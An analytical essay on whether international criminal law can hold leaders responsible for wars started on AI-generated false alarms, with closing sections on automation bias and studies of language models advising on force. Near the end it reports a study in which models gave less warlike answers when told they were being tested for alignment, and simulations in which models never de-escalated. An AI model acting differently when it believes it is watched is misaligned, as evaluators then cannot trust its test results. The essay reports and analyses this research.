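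Accepting recklessness has some legal support. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, relying on the word "wilfully" in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Coco gives the example of a general who deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters. The weapon then destroys a school. Under the tribunal's approach, the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator.

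That precedent does not extend to aggression. Article 8 bis does not contain the word "wilfully", and the Elements expressly require awareness of the relevant facts. Even if the ICC accepted recklessness for some war crimes, a prosecutor in an aggression case would still have to prove knowledge.

A commander who approves thousands of strikes using a system that misidentifies one target in ten can be virtually certain that some of the strikes will hit the wrong people. It is disputed whether that is enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but it is much closer to knowledge than doubt about a single strike. By contrast, a head of government who acts on one alarm cannot be virtually certain of error merely because one alarm in ten is false.

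The debate is more useful for automated self-defence, where the leader authorises a system in advance and the attack is a future consequence. Greipl explains that a system that learns from data can behave in ways that even its programmers cannot predict precisely. An operator may therefore not know what it will do, even if it usually performs well. A leader who knew only that armed underwater vehicles might one day sink a foreign ship would not meet Article 30's standard of virtual certainty. The answer could change if the vehicles had already fired on foreign ships twice in the same strait and the leader sent them back with the same settings.

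An accused leader may also not have known the scale of the force used. The experts at Montreux imagined a leader who planned a small border skirmish that grew, without the leader's knowledge, into a large invasion. They accepted that this leader arguably should not be criminally liable, because the leader did not know the facts that made the violation manifest. The same would apply to a minister who authorised a few warning shots that the vehicles escalated into a naval battle before anyone could intervene. That defence would weaken quickly once the minister learned of the battle and had the power to stop it.

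Coco reports a proposal by Christine Carpenter to change the rule by imposing strict liability for "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks. Whether an attack is ultrahazardous would depend on the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could remove it, and how unusual the activity is. According to the Bemba decision, the Rome Statute does not permit criminal responsibility based on strict liability, so states would have to amend the treaty. Strict liability would also punish a leader who checked everything and was still deceived. A narrower amendment could cover recklessness. It would apply to a leader who recognised a serious risk that the alarm was false and attacked anyway, but not to one who carelessly failed to notice the risk.

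## Whether command responsibility reaches leaders who relied on AI

A leader who believed a false alarm without checking it would probably escape conviction under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, because that article requires knowledge. A prosecutor who cannot prove that a president disbelieved an AI warning might therefore turn to the lower "should have known" test, under which Jean-Pierre Bemba stood trial as a commander. But command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes committed by their subordinates, so the prosecutor would first have to identify a subordinate who committed aggression.

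### From Yamashita to Bemba

The modern doctrine goes back to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines while they killed civilians on a huge scale. His lawyers argued that the American advance had cut him off from his units, but a US military commission in Manila convicted him. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and he was hanged in 1946. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the charge did not even allege that Yamashita knew of the crimes. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani treats the case as a turning point because it made a commander answerable for what he failed to prevent as well as for what he ordered.

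States wrote command responsibility into a treaty in 1977, in Article 86(2) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Amnesty International calls this article the first comprehensive codification of the doctrine. It covers superiors who knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that subordinates were committing crimes. States included the doctrine again in Article 28 of the Rome Statute in 1998.

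Coco reduces command responsibility to three elements. The superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, must have known or had reason to know of it, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish those responsible. Effective control means the "material ability" to prevent or punish the crime, so a title alone is not enough. Failing to prevent a crime and failing to punish it are separate grounds of liability. There must also be an underlying crime, which Case Matrix Network's guidelines on the doctrine list as a separate element.

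According to ICC Forum's *Alternative Reality*, the trial judges convicted Bemba under Article 28(a) on 21 March 2016 for murder, rape and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. He was sentenced to 18 years, but the appeals judges acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought that the trial judges had made too little allowance for the difficulty of commanding troops in another country, and that a court must identify what the commander should have done in the actual circumstances. A prosecutor in an AI case would likewise have to name a particular step, such as a check or an order, that the leader could have taken in time, and could not simply argue that the leader should have supervised the system better.

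The case also left open whether the superior's failure must have helped cause the crime. Article 28 refers to crimes committed "as a result of" a failure to exercise proper control, and Coco notes that two of the appeals judges acknowledged the controversy.

### Different tests for generals and civilians

Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* (Public.Law) treats military commanders more strictly than other superiors. Under Article 28(a), a military commander, or a person "effectively acting as a military commander", is responsible if they knew or "should have known" that their forces were committing crimes or about to commit them. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, describe this as a negligence standard and add that a commander must look for reasonably available information and may not simply trust what subordinates say.

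The second part, quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, covers all other superiors, including most civilian ministers. They are responsible if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. If a report of a massacre lies unread at headquarters, a general who should have asked for it may be guilty, but a civilian minister who never saw it is not, because the minister could not have consciously disregarded it.

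A head of government could fall under either test. A president who gives commanders operational orders every day looks like a person acting as a military commander, while a prime minister who leaves operations to the defence minister looks like a civilian superior. The test may even vary by subordinate, because the civilian test applies to relationships that the military test does not cover. A president could therefore face the stricter military test for the chief of staff's crimes and the more lenient civilian test for the foreign minister's.

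Under either test, the superior's knowledge must concern a subordinate's crime, which limits Article 28's usefulness in AI cases. A president who reads a test report showing that a warning system often raises false alarms does not learn from it that anybody is committing aggression. The president would learn that from a message saying that the chief of staff knows the latest alarm is false and is preparing to bomb anyway.

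### The AI system as the subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat military AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders have the same duties towards them as towards soldiers. If this approach were applied to aggression, a president would be responsible for a warning system's error much as generals are responsible for their troops' actions.

Coco gives two reasons why an AI system cannot count as a subordinate under the present law of command responsibility. First, controlling an algorithm is different in kind from controlling people. Second, the doctrine requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, which only a person capable of forming a guilty mind can do, so there is no crime by the AI system that a leader could have failed to prevent.

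The case for command responsibility is weaker still for aggression. A decision-support system only advises, and others use the force. An automated self-defence system does use force, and if it sinks another state's warships, the state that deployed it may well have committed an act of aggression. But Article 28 applies to crimes, and the crime of aggression is a leader's part in that act. The system cannot commit that crime because it has no position of leadership and no knowledge.

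Zamani also argues that a commander can hardly have effective control over a system that needs no human input once activated. This seems the lesser difficulty, because a minister who can order armed vessels out of a disputed strait can prevent them from firing there, even if nobody can stop a particular shot. The main obstacle is the lack of an underlying crime, which better supervision of the machine would not change.

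### Analysts and staff officers as the subordinates

The doctrine applies more naturally when subordinates use the system. Coco accepts that a superior can be responsible when subordinates criminally misuse AI, provided the superior knew or should have known and did nothing. Suppose a program lists certain people as fighters, and analysts therefore keep approving air strikes on them despite knowing they are civilians. The analysts commit war crimes, and their commander may be guilty too.

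If the same analysts turn a doubtful forecast into a confident warning and the president goes to war, they have not committed aggression under the Rome Statute, because its leadership requirement excludes them. This is true even of an intelligence officer who invents a forecast to start a war. A president who ignored signs of the fabrication therefore had no crime of aggression by a subordinate to prevent.

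At a 2004 meeting in Princeton, whose report the ICC Assembly of States Parties published, some participants wanted to apply the rule on contributing to a group's crime to aggression without limiting it to leaders. They said this could make members of the intelligence community criminally responsible, even though they had no direct control over the state. States later added Article 25(3 bis), which confines every form of participation to leaders. Without that limit, a head of government might have been responsible, as a superior, for intelligence staff who contributed to aggression.

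Even without the leadership requirement, command responsibility would seldom apply to an AI error. The doctrine was designed for superiors who let others commit crimes. When an AI system raises a false alarm, the analyst, the general and the minister typically all believe it. None of them then has the mental element of aggression, so no subordinate is guilty of the crime.

### A minister or chief of staff as the subordinate

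Some subordinates can commit aggression, because more than one person in a state can meet the leadership requirement. Nerlich (2017), in *The Crime of Aggression and Modes of Liability*, argues that control can be effective without being complete, since otherwise only an absolute dictator would qualify and arguably none of the Nuremberg defendants would have. He also notes that Article 8 bis refers to control over the state's "political or military action", which is wider than control over the particular attack. A defence minister or senior general could therefore meet the requirement alongside the head of government, even if someone else was central to the decision.

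Article 28 requires a subordinate who can commit the crime. Nerlich writes about accomplices, but his reading also allows for such a subordinate. Suppose a president has authorised the chief of staff to order immediate strikes if bombers approach. The warning system reports bombers, but the chief of staff learns that they are airliners, conceals this and orders the strikes. A week earlier, an officer had told the president that the chief of staff was looking for an excuse to attack and had begun to suppress reports that contradicted the system, and the president did nothing.

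In this example the chief of staff has committed aggression, assuming that the strikes are serious enough and that a general with such authority counts as a leader. The president had effective control, because the president could have withdrawn that authority with one telephone call. If the president was effectively acting as a military commander, the officer's warning strongly supports the argument that the president should have known. A prosecutor could also point to a specific measure that the president failed to take, as the Bemba appeal requires.

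The argument works much less well if the president gave the order. Suppose the chief of staff passes on the alarm, conceals that the aircraft are airliners, and the deceived president orders the strikes. On paper, the chief of staff has committed aggression through an innocent president. To convict the president too, the prosecutor would have to argue that the president failed to prevent a subordinate's crime by giving the order that carried it out, which amounts to a failure to restrain oneself. The president would be acquitted under Article 30 of giving that order, and it is hard to believe that the drafters of Article 28 meant to convict the same person for the same order under a lower standard.

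The duty to punish could matter in this second case. If the strikes end on the first day and the president discovers the deception later, the president is not guilty of continuing them. But a president who then protects the chief of staff and keeps the matter from the prosecutors has failed to punish, which is a separate ground of liability. The causation dispute complicates this charge, because a failure to punish an attack cannot have caused that attack. If the ICC did require a causal link, it would have to accept a looser connection between the failure and the original crime or drop the charge.

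Article 28 has a narrow use, against a head of government who let a guilty minister or general take the country to war. It adds little if the head of government knew what was happening, because someone who knows of a colleague's planned aggression, has the power to stop it and chooses not to may already be a participant under the ordinary rules. Article 28 would mainly add liability for leaders who did not know.

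### Whether Article 28 covers aggression at all

Most of the diplomats who drafted the definition of the crime thought Article 28 did not apply to it. A 2002 draft expressly excluded the article. At the 2004 Princeton meeting, some participants thought the article might apply in borderline situations, where a "second-level commander" had taken over a leadership role that the superior was not fully exercising. A president who leaves the warning system and the firing authority to the chief of staff fits that description fairly well. The prevailing view was still that the exclusion should stay.

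The question came up again the next year. According to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Informal inter-sessional meeting of the Special Working Group* (2005), most participants thought that the "essence and the nature" of a leadership crime made Article 28 inapplicable, but they could not agree on whether the Statute should say so. Some feared that excluding one article by name would imply that all the others applied, which would oblige them to check the whole Statute. In 2006 the working group postponed the question until it had a further discussion paper (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2006). The amendments adopted at Kampala in 2010 do not mention Article 28.

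*The Crime of Aggression and Article 25, paragraph 3, of the Statute* (2005), a paper written for the negotiations, helps explain the drafters' reasoning. It observes that no individual can carry out a state's use of force alone, and that even the top leader has to act through soldiers and officials. In a war crimes case, command responsibility links a distant superior to what soldiers did. The definition of aggression already makes that link because it is written for such superiors. On this view, there is usually no gap for Article 28 to fill.

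The wording of the Statute favours applying command responsibility to aggression. Article 28 covers "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court", and aggression is one of them. The leadership clause in Article 25(3 bis) limits only "the provisions of this article", meaning Article 25. Under the usual rules for interpreting treaties, a clear text prevails, and judges look to the negotiations mainly to confirm its meaning or resolve an ambiguity. A prosecutor could fairly say that states discussed an exclusion for years and did not adopt one.

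In 2005, some delegates worried about leaders who could have stopped an aggression and did not. Others replied that covering such leaders did not require Article 28, and suggested deleting the word "actively" from a draft that punished leaders who participated "actively" in aggression. The final definition does not contain the word, which leaves room to convict a leader who knowingly stood by. That leader would be convicted as a participant in the crime itself, and the full requirement of knowledge would still apply.

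The Rome Statute's text allows a court to apply Article 28 to aggression, but its negotiating history is a good reason to do so sparingly. The case for applying it is strongest against a head of government who ignored clear signs that a subordinate leader was about to attack, and weakest against one who was deceived into ordering an attack. No court has ruled on either situation, and a defendant could invoke the principle that doubts about the definition of a crime favour the accused.

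### Reforms proposed for war crimes

Scharf and Bazzy wrote about war crimes and the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel. According to the press reports they rely on, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled Hamas operatives, and at first marked as many as 37,000 men as potential militants. It was wrong about one time in ten. Analysts often spent 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male. Scharf and Bazzy think human approval was close to a formality in these conditions.

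They reject strict liability because international criminal law has traditionally required moral fault. Instead, they ask judges to adapt two existing doctrines, without a new treaty. The first is command responsibility. A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to test and update the system, and the duty to intervene would mean monitoring the system and being able to override it. The duty to punish would apply to the people behind the system, since punishing a program is pointless. Developers, procurement officers and operators would count as "de facto" commanders of the parts of the system they control.

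The other doctrine is accessory liability. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro, partly by supplying weapons. They read the judgment as flexible about the mental element. They would apply it to anyone who knowingly deploys a system with foreseeable risks, and would treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator".

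Zamani reads the same case the opposite way, arguing that the ICC declined to extend liability to people who merely foresaw or accepted a risk. His reading fits the Statute better, because the provision used against Katanga, Article 25(3)(d), depends on a group's criminal purpose or intention, not on awareness of a risk. Coco adds that the provision refers to a "group of persons", which presupposes human perpetrators and so excludes programs.

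The "digital subordinate" has a similar weakness. Scharf and Bazzy concede that decision-support systems have no intent and that prosecutors must look for blameworthy people. Once prosecutors find them, calling the software a subordinate adds little except the commander's negligence standard. Introducing that standard may be the point of the proposal, but it is a large change to make by analogy. It is also hard to see a programmer as a commander, because the programmer may have no power to stop the system being used after delivery.

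Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" against commanders who authorise high-risk decision-support systems or fail to prevent their use. Commanders would be liable unless they showed due diligence in deploying the system. This would change how fault is proved but keep the existing legal categories. Cho presents it as a compromise that keeps liability based on fault but overcomes the difficulty of proving fault when nobody can see how a system reached its output.

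Cho's presumption has practical appeal because a leader may currently be legally safer for not asking for a second opinion. Under the presumption, only a leader who had checked would have something to show the court.

### Carrying the reforms over to aggression

Scharf and Bazzy's proposal would produce few new defendants for aggression. Calling a procurement officer the commander of a warning system does not put that officer in a position to direct the state. The proposal would affect only people who already meet the leadership requirement, and for them negligence would be enough where knowledge is now required. A head of government could then be guilty because they should have known that the system would raise a false alarm.

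Judges could not properly extend command responsibility to these leaders on their own. The Elements of Crimes require awareness of the facts that made the force unlawful, and the Rome Statute forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Critics already object to command responsibility for war crimes because a commander can be convicted, through negligence, of an offence that requires intent. The objection would be stronger for aggression, because there would be no subordinate with a guilty mind, as there is in a war crimes case.

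Cho's presumption fits aggression even less well, because recklessness is not enough for the crime. Even if the defence failed to rebut it, the presumption would establish only recklessness, and the leader would be acquitted. For the presumption to work, states would have to accept recklessness for aggression as well, or presume that the leader knew the alarm was false. The second option would be indefensible, because a leader who fails to check an alarm often believes it.

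The presumption also conflicts with the rights of the accused. Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal", and Cho's proposal almost fits that description. When the drafters of the crime of aggression discussed whether the Security Council should decide first that a state had committed aggression, participants cited the same provision, and in 2006 many insisted that the defence must be able to challenge such a finding in court. It would be odd to let the defence contest whether an act of aggression took place and then presume the accused's guilty mind.

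Shifting the burden of proof would be particularly hard on a former head of government. Deeks's proposal to put the burden on the state makes sense because the state holds the files and usually faces only a claim for compensation. A former president faces prison and doesn't have the test reports and logs, which may be secret and may be held by a successor who wants a conviction. A prime minister two weeks in office would have to account for a system that someone else chose and tested. Even a good warning system may raise mostly false alarms, so almost every such system could count as high-risk, and the presumption would apply nearly every time a leader acted on one.

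Judges can get some of the benefit without reversing the burden of proof, because they can already infer actual knowledge from a leader's refusal to check. But the Statute also forbids them from treating the defendant's silence at trial as evidence of guilt. Courts will convict fewer careless leaders this way than under Cho's method, though those they convict will have had actual knowledge.

If states want to punish carelessness in going to war, creating a separate offence would be fairer than extending the crime of aggression to cover it. Coco mentions a reading of command responsibility as a separate offence of failing to act, which might develop into a broader duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, even where AI is involved. A comparable offence for the resort to force could punish a leader who ordered an attack without making checks that time allowed, such as a telephone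 call. The prosecutor would still have to prove that failure, but the leader would be convicted and sentenced for carelessness, not for the same crime as a leader who set out to conquer a neighbour.

National parliaments could create such an offence for their own leaders, though a governing party has little reason to vote for it. Creating it at the ICC would require amending the Statute, and amendments to its general rules, such as Articles 28 and 67, bind member states only once seven-eighths of them have ratified. Until then, a court would have to apply Article 28 as it stands and look for a guilty minister or general beneath the head of government.

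## Dividing responsibility among many people

A false alarm can lead a state into an unlawful war for which no court convicts anyone. This can happen when the analysts have no power to direct the state, the head of government believes the alarm, and no general between them is guilty. People will still want to know who was to blame, but an inquiry will have difficulty telling them because so many people have a part in any large government decision. This problem is much older than AI.

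### The many-hands problem

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observes that many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thinks the usual responses distort the idea of responsibility. A hierarchical view blames whoever is at the top, even for things that person could not have known, and lets everyone else off. A collective view blames the whole organisation, so an official who raised doubts is blamed as much as one who suppressed them.

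Thompson would judge officials one at a time. He asks whether a person's acts or omissions helped cause the result, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials commonly excuse themselves on the first point by saying that they only gave advice or that someone else would have done the same in their place, and on the second by saying that they did not know or were following orders.

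### Britain and the Iraq war

Britain joined the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 on the ground that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction in defiance of the Security Council, but he had not. An inquiry under Sir John Chilcot published its report in July 2016. The case did not involve AI forecasts, but it shows that many people can help a government get a threat wrong.

The Chilcot inquiry found failures at almost every stage. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, circulated reports from a source who turned out to be lying, and did not tell the prime minister's office when it found out. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, never examined the possibility that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The prime minister, Tony Blair, told the public that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still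 producing chemical and biological weapons. The committee should have told him that the intelligence had not established this. On 7 March the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised that a further Security Council resolution would be the safest legal course. Within a week he concluded that the invasion would be lawful without one, provided Blair confirmed that Iraq was in further breach of its obligations. Blair confirmed this, but the inquiry could not clearly establish on what basis. The cabinet never saw the advice of 7 March, and the House of Commons approved the war by 412 votes to 149.

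Almost everyone involved could point to someone else. Goldsmith relied on Blair for the facts, Blair relied on Goldsmith for the law, and the cabinet and Parliament relied on both. Thompson's tests distinguish their responsibility better than either of the usual views. Blair's part was the largest. His ignorance is partly excusable because the committee did not correct him, but the inquiry also found that nobody challenged the flawed assessments, and a prime minister is unusually well placed to do so. A backbencher who voted for war after reading the government's published dossier has a much stronger claim not to have known. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned that month and wrote that unlawful force on such a scale amounted to the crime of aggression. Her resignation makes it harder for her colleagues to claim they were compelled.

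The British response to the Iraq war mostly followed the views of responsibility that Thompson rejects. Lord Butler, who reviewed the intelligence in 2004, treated the errors as collective. In his report, he hoped that John Scarlett, who had chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, would still take up his appointment as head of MI6, and Scarlett did. When Chilcot reported, Blair took full responsibility for any mistakes and maintained that the decision to go to war had been right. The Commons later voted 439 to 70 against a further parliamentary examination of what he had said before the war.

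### What AI adds

Most of the people who contributed to Britain's decision on Iraq were politicians or public servants, but using AI involves many others. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence projects that use language models. Scale AI made one of these products, Defense Llama, by adapting a Meta model to propose courses of action and analyse adversaries. Another, Thunderforge, is a prototype for war planning from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. If a forecast from one of these tools proved wrong, an inquiry would have to ask how the original developer trained the model, what a second company changed, which data the military connected to it and who wrote the question. Some of those people might live abroad, and none of them would answer to Parliament as a minister does.

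Machine learning also makes it harder to find out what each person contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. Leveson and Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others. But they could identify the faulty instructions in the software. A model trained on millions of documents may have no faulty line of code that can be traced to the person who wrote it.

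The AI system itself can also seem to be at fault. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. The sample was small, and the AI chose the crime by itself, which is more like automated self-defence than a forecast given to a leader.

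Research on advice suggests that people blame AI advisers less than human ones. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) reports that when a person followed advice to act generously, observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one, with average scores of 37.5 and 35. Acting generously is very different from going to war, but the public may be no more forgiving of a president who blames a computer's forecast than of one who blames the head of intelligence.

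### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as computer systems become more complex and harder to control, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the systems do. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He imagined a weapon that kills people it should have spared, and asked who could fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict its choices once it had learned from experience. The commander sent it into battle but did not determine whom it attacked. Punishing the machine, Sparrow argued, would be meaningless. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

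Sparrow excuses the commander because the machine made the choice. This argument applies quite well to automated self-defence, where a system may sink a foreign warship that nobody decided to attack. It applies less well to decision-support systems, because a head of government who orders an air strike on a system's advice has made the choice personally. The leader may be able to plead ignorance, but that is a different excuse and depends on what the leader could have found out.

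Kevin Jon Heller, the critic of the "control or direct" test, argues that people are opaque too, because nobody can observe the mental processes behind a soldier's decision and soldiers' own explanations may be unreliable. If we can judge soldiers despite this, he argues, an algorithm's opacity should not be decisive either. Marta Bo's objection to comparing soldiers with machines also applies here, because asking which is more opaque distracts from the organisation that combined them.

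Heller is right that opacity alone does not create a responsibility gap. Blair could not see into the minds of the Joint Intelligence Committee's members, but he could question them, and they could be embarrassed, demoted or called before an inquiry. An analyst who cannot explain a bad judgment is still responsible for making it. When a model's forecast cannot be explained, responsibility has to go to the people who chose, tested and trusted the model, and it may be unclear how much each of them could have known. Bo's answer is more useful for an inquiry into a war because it directs attention to those people.

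Another reply to Sparrow is that too many people are responsible, not too few. In the earlier example of the false report of enemy bombers, an engineer may have left out civilian flight data, a test officer may have passed the system in a hurry, an official may have lowered the alert threshold, an analyst may have removed a caveat, and the head of government may have declined to telephone the air force. Each of them could have acted differently, and any one of them might have prevented the war by doing so. But no single failing seems bad enough to deserve blame for a war.

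Both sides can be right, because many people may deserve blame even when nobody can be convicted. For aggression, the law itself, more than the use of AI, explains why so few people can be convicted. The leadership requirement excludes engineers and analysts, and the knowledge requirement protects a leader who was merely careless. A moral gap, in which nobody deserves blame, would arise only if everyone took reasonable care and the system still failed. Governments could narrow even that gap by naming people in advance to answer for a system, an approach known as proxy responsibility.

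### Blame in the wrong place

The political scientist Toni Erskine worries instead that leaders may behave as though the machine shared their responsibility, whether or not philosophers find a real responsibility gap. To be morally responsible, an agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on them. Adults can do this, and Erskine argues that states can too, because they have procedures for making and reviewing decisions. Current AI systems cannot, so when a leader treats a decision as partly the computer's, the computer cannot take on the responsibility the leader gives up.

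Erskine calls this misplaced responsibility and is mostly concerned with what happens before a war. A person who feels less responsible may check less. She gives the example of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that can find and track targets by itself but can't fire until an operator enters a password and authorises it. An operator who accepts each target without question still follows the procedure but no longer feels like the person deciding. A cabinet could slip into the same habit if it approved a system's recommendations week after week.

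Blame can also fall on a person who had very little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) summarises her idea as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the commentary focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish pointed out that years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

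In a war that began with a false forecast, the nearest operator would probably be the analyst on duty. The leadership requirement protects that analyst from a charge of aggression at the ICC, but not from dismissal, a military disciplinary hearing or public blame. A government under pressure has an interest in blaming the war on the analyst's mistake. If the analyst had only a few seconds to check the output, an inquiry should be suspicious of any account in which the analyst is more to blame than the people who set that limit.

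### How readily people defer to machines

Both a leader and an analyst might plead automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among the best informed. The experiment did not test heads of government, but if they follow the same pattern, a leader who knows a little about AI may be a worse judge of its forecasts than one who knows nothing about it.

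Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. Each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the AI's advice was wrong. The analysis focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful look would have given the right answer. Across all of these rounds, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

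Both groups made the opposite error, failing to follow correct advice, far more often, in about 45 per cent of the same rounds. The researchers caution that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer. A leader could therefore also go wrong by ignoring a system that correctly reported no threat, and could not then blame the system.

The cadets seemed to pay attention to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but cannot prove it, and the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public sample. The task was also much simpler than a decision about war, because participants could look again at a picture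 of an aircraft, while leaders may have to judge whether an attack is coming.

Given these results, an official with good training has a weaker excuse for accepting a bad output, and a ministry that provides no training takes on some of the fault. Kahn and colleagues also directly answer the crumple zone problem, arguing that if standing procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the responsibility lies with the senior people who wrote them.

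In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the United States will draw its generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer rated a series of hypothetical AI systems that varied in nine ways, such as precision, human control, regulation and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. For the systems that killed the most civilians, it was 0.47.

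Lushenko concludes that officers do not simply defer to machines and that their trust depends on several conditions. This is only indirect evidence about deliberations over going to war, because the officers rated military technology that the Army was using in a large war already under way, and Lushenko assumes that their attitudes would carry over. He also acknowledges that a survey lacks the exhaustion and fear of a crisis. It is slightly troubling that one officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", as if enough accuracy could make up for having nobody to answer for the remaining errors.

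Even decades later, it can be hard to tell whether people deferred to a machine or overrode it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of too much trust in a machine. In its account, two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification because they assumed that its advanced Aegis combat system gave its crew better information. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the output. Both accounts can be true if the other captains trusted Aegis while the *Vincennes*'s crew did not. An inquiry that asked only whether "the Navy" had relied on its computer would have missed this difference.

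### How language models advise on force

The quality of the advice matters as well as people's readiness to follow it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly. Deadlines also changed how often the models won. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one.

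A leader who asks a model the same question twice may get two different answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which state was making the decision, and asked every version five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The models also differed, with one choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers and another in 23 per cent. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

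In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to order a full-scale war. The average was 20.7. When he added a sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down. The likelihood of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 with it. A ministry that tests a model before buying it could therefore honestly report that the model had passed its safety tests and still receive more warlike advice in a crisis.

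In Chupilkin's scenario, the stated aim of the war was to force another government to change its policy. That is not self-defence, so the lawful answer was always zero, a point he does not discuss. The five factors he varied covered success, public support, casualties and cost, but not legality. Briefings on real wars can also omit legality, and if a model is asked only whether a war will succeed, its answer need not mention the UN Charter.

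These experiments show that a model's advice depends on choices people make, including which model to buy, how to word the question and how many times to ask it. The people who make those choices therefore help shape the advice. An adviser who ran a model once and presented the result as a settled assessment would have little excuse, since asking again takes almost no effort. None of the experiments shows how a classified military system behaves, and results for particular models quickly become outdated.

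### Whether better tools would mean better decisions

The philosopher Karina Vold makes a case for using AI systems to advise military commanders, without recommending that governments adopt them. She starts from the weaknesses of human judgment, which is subject to over 200 documented biases. Commanders also rely heavily on intuition, according to a study based on interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and staff officers. Vold wants to sharpen that intuition with systems that advise but never decide. A system could compare terrain, weather and forces, and rank the possible courses of action when there is no time to develop them all. It could produce diagrams that help a commander picture how a plan might unfold. It could also warn people that they are too tired to think clearly. The advisers who met in the White House Situation Room the day after the 11 September 2001 attacks,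 for example, had eyes puffy from lack of sleep.

Her suggestion about fatigue is the most attractive for decisions to go to war, because it does not involve choosing whom to attack. Ranking options is riskier, because a tool that shortens the list could hide the peaceful option as easily as a bad military one. The Joint Intelligence Committee's worst omission was a possibility that nobody examined. The same software could be set to argue that there is no threat, which would have been useful in London in 2002.

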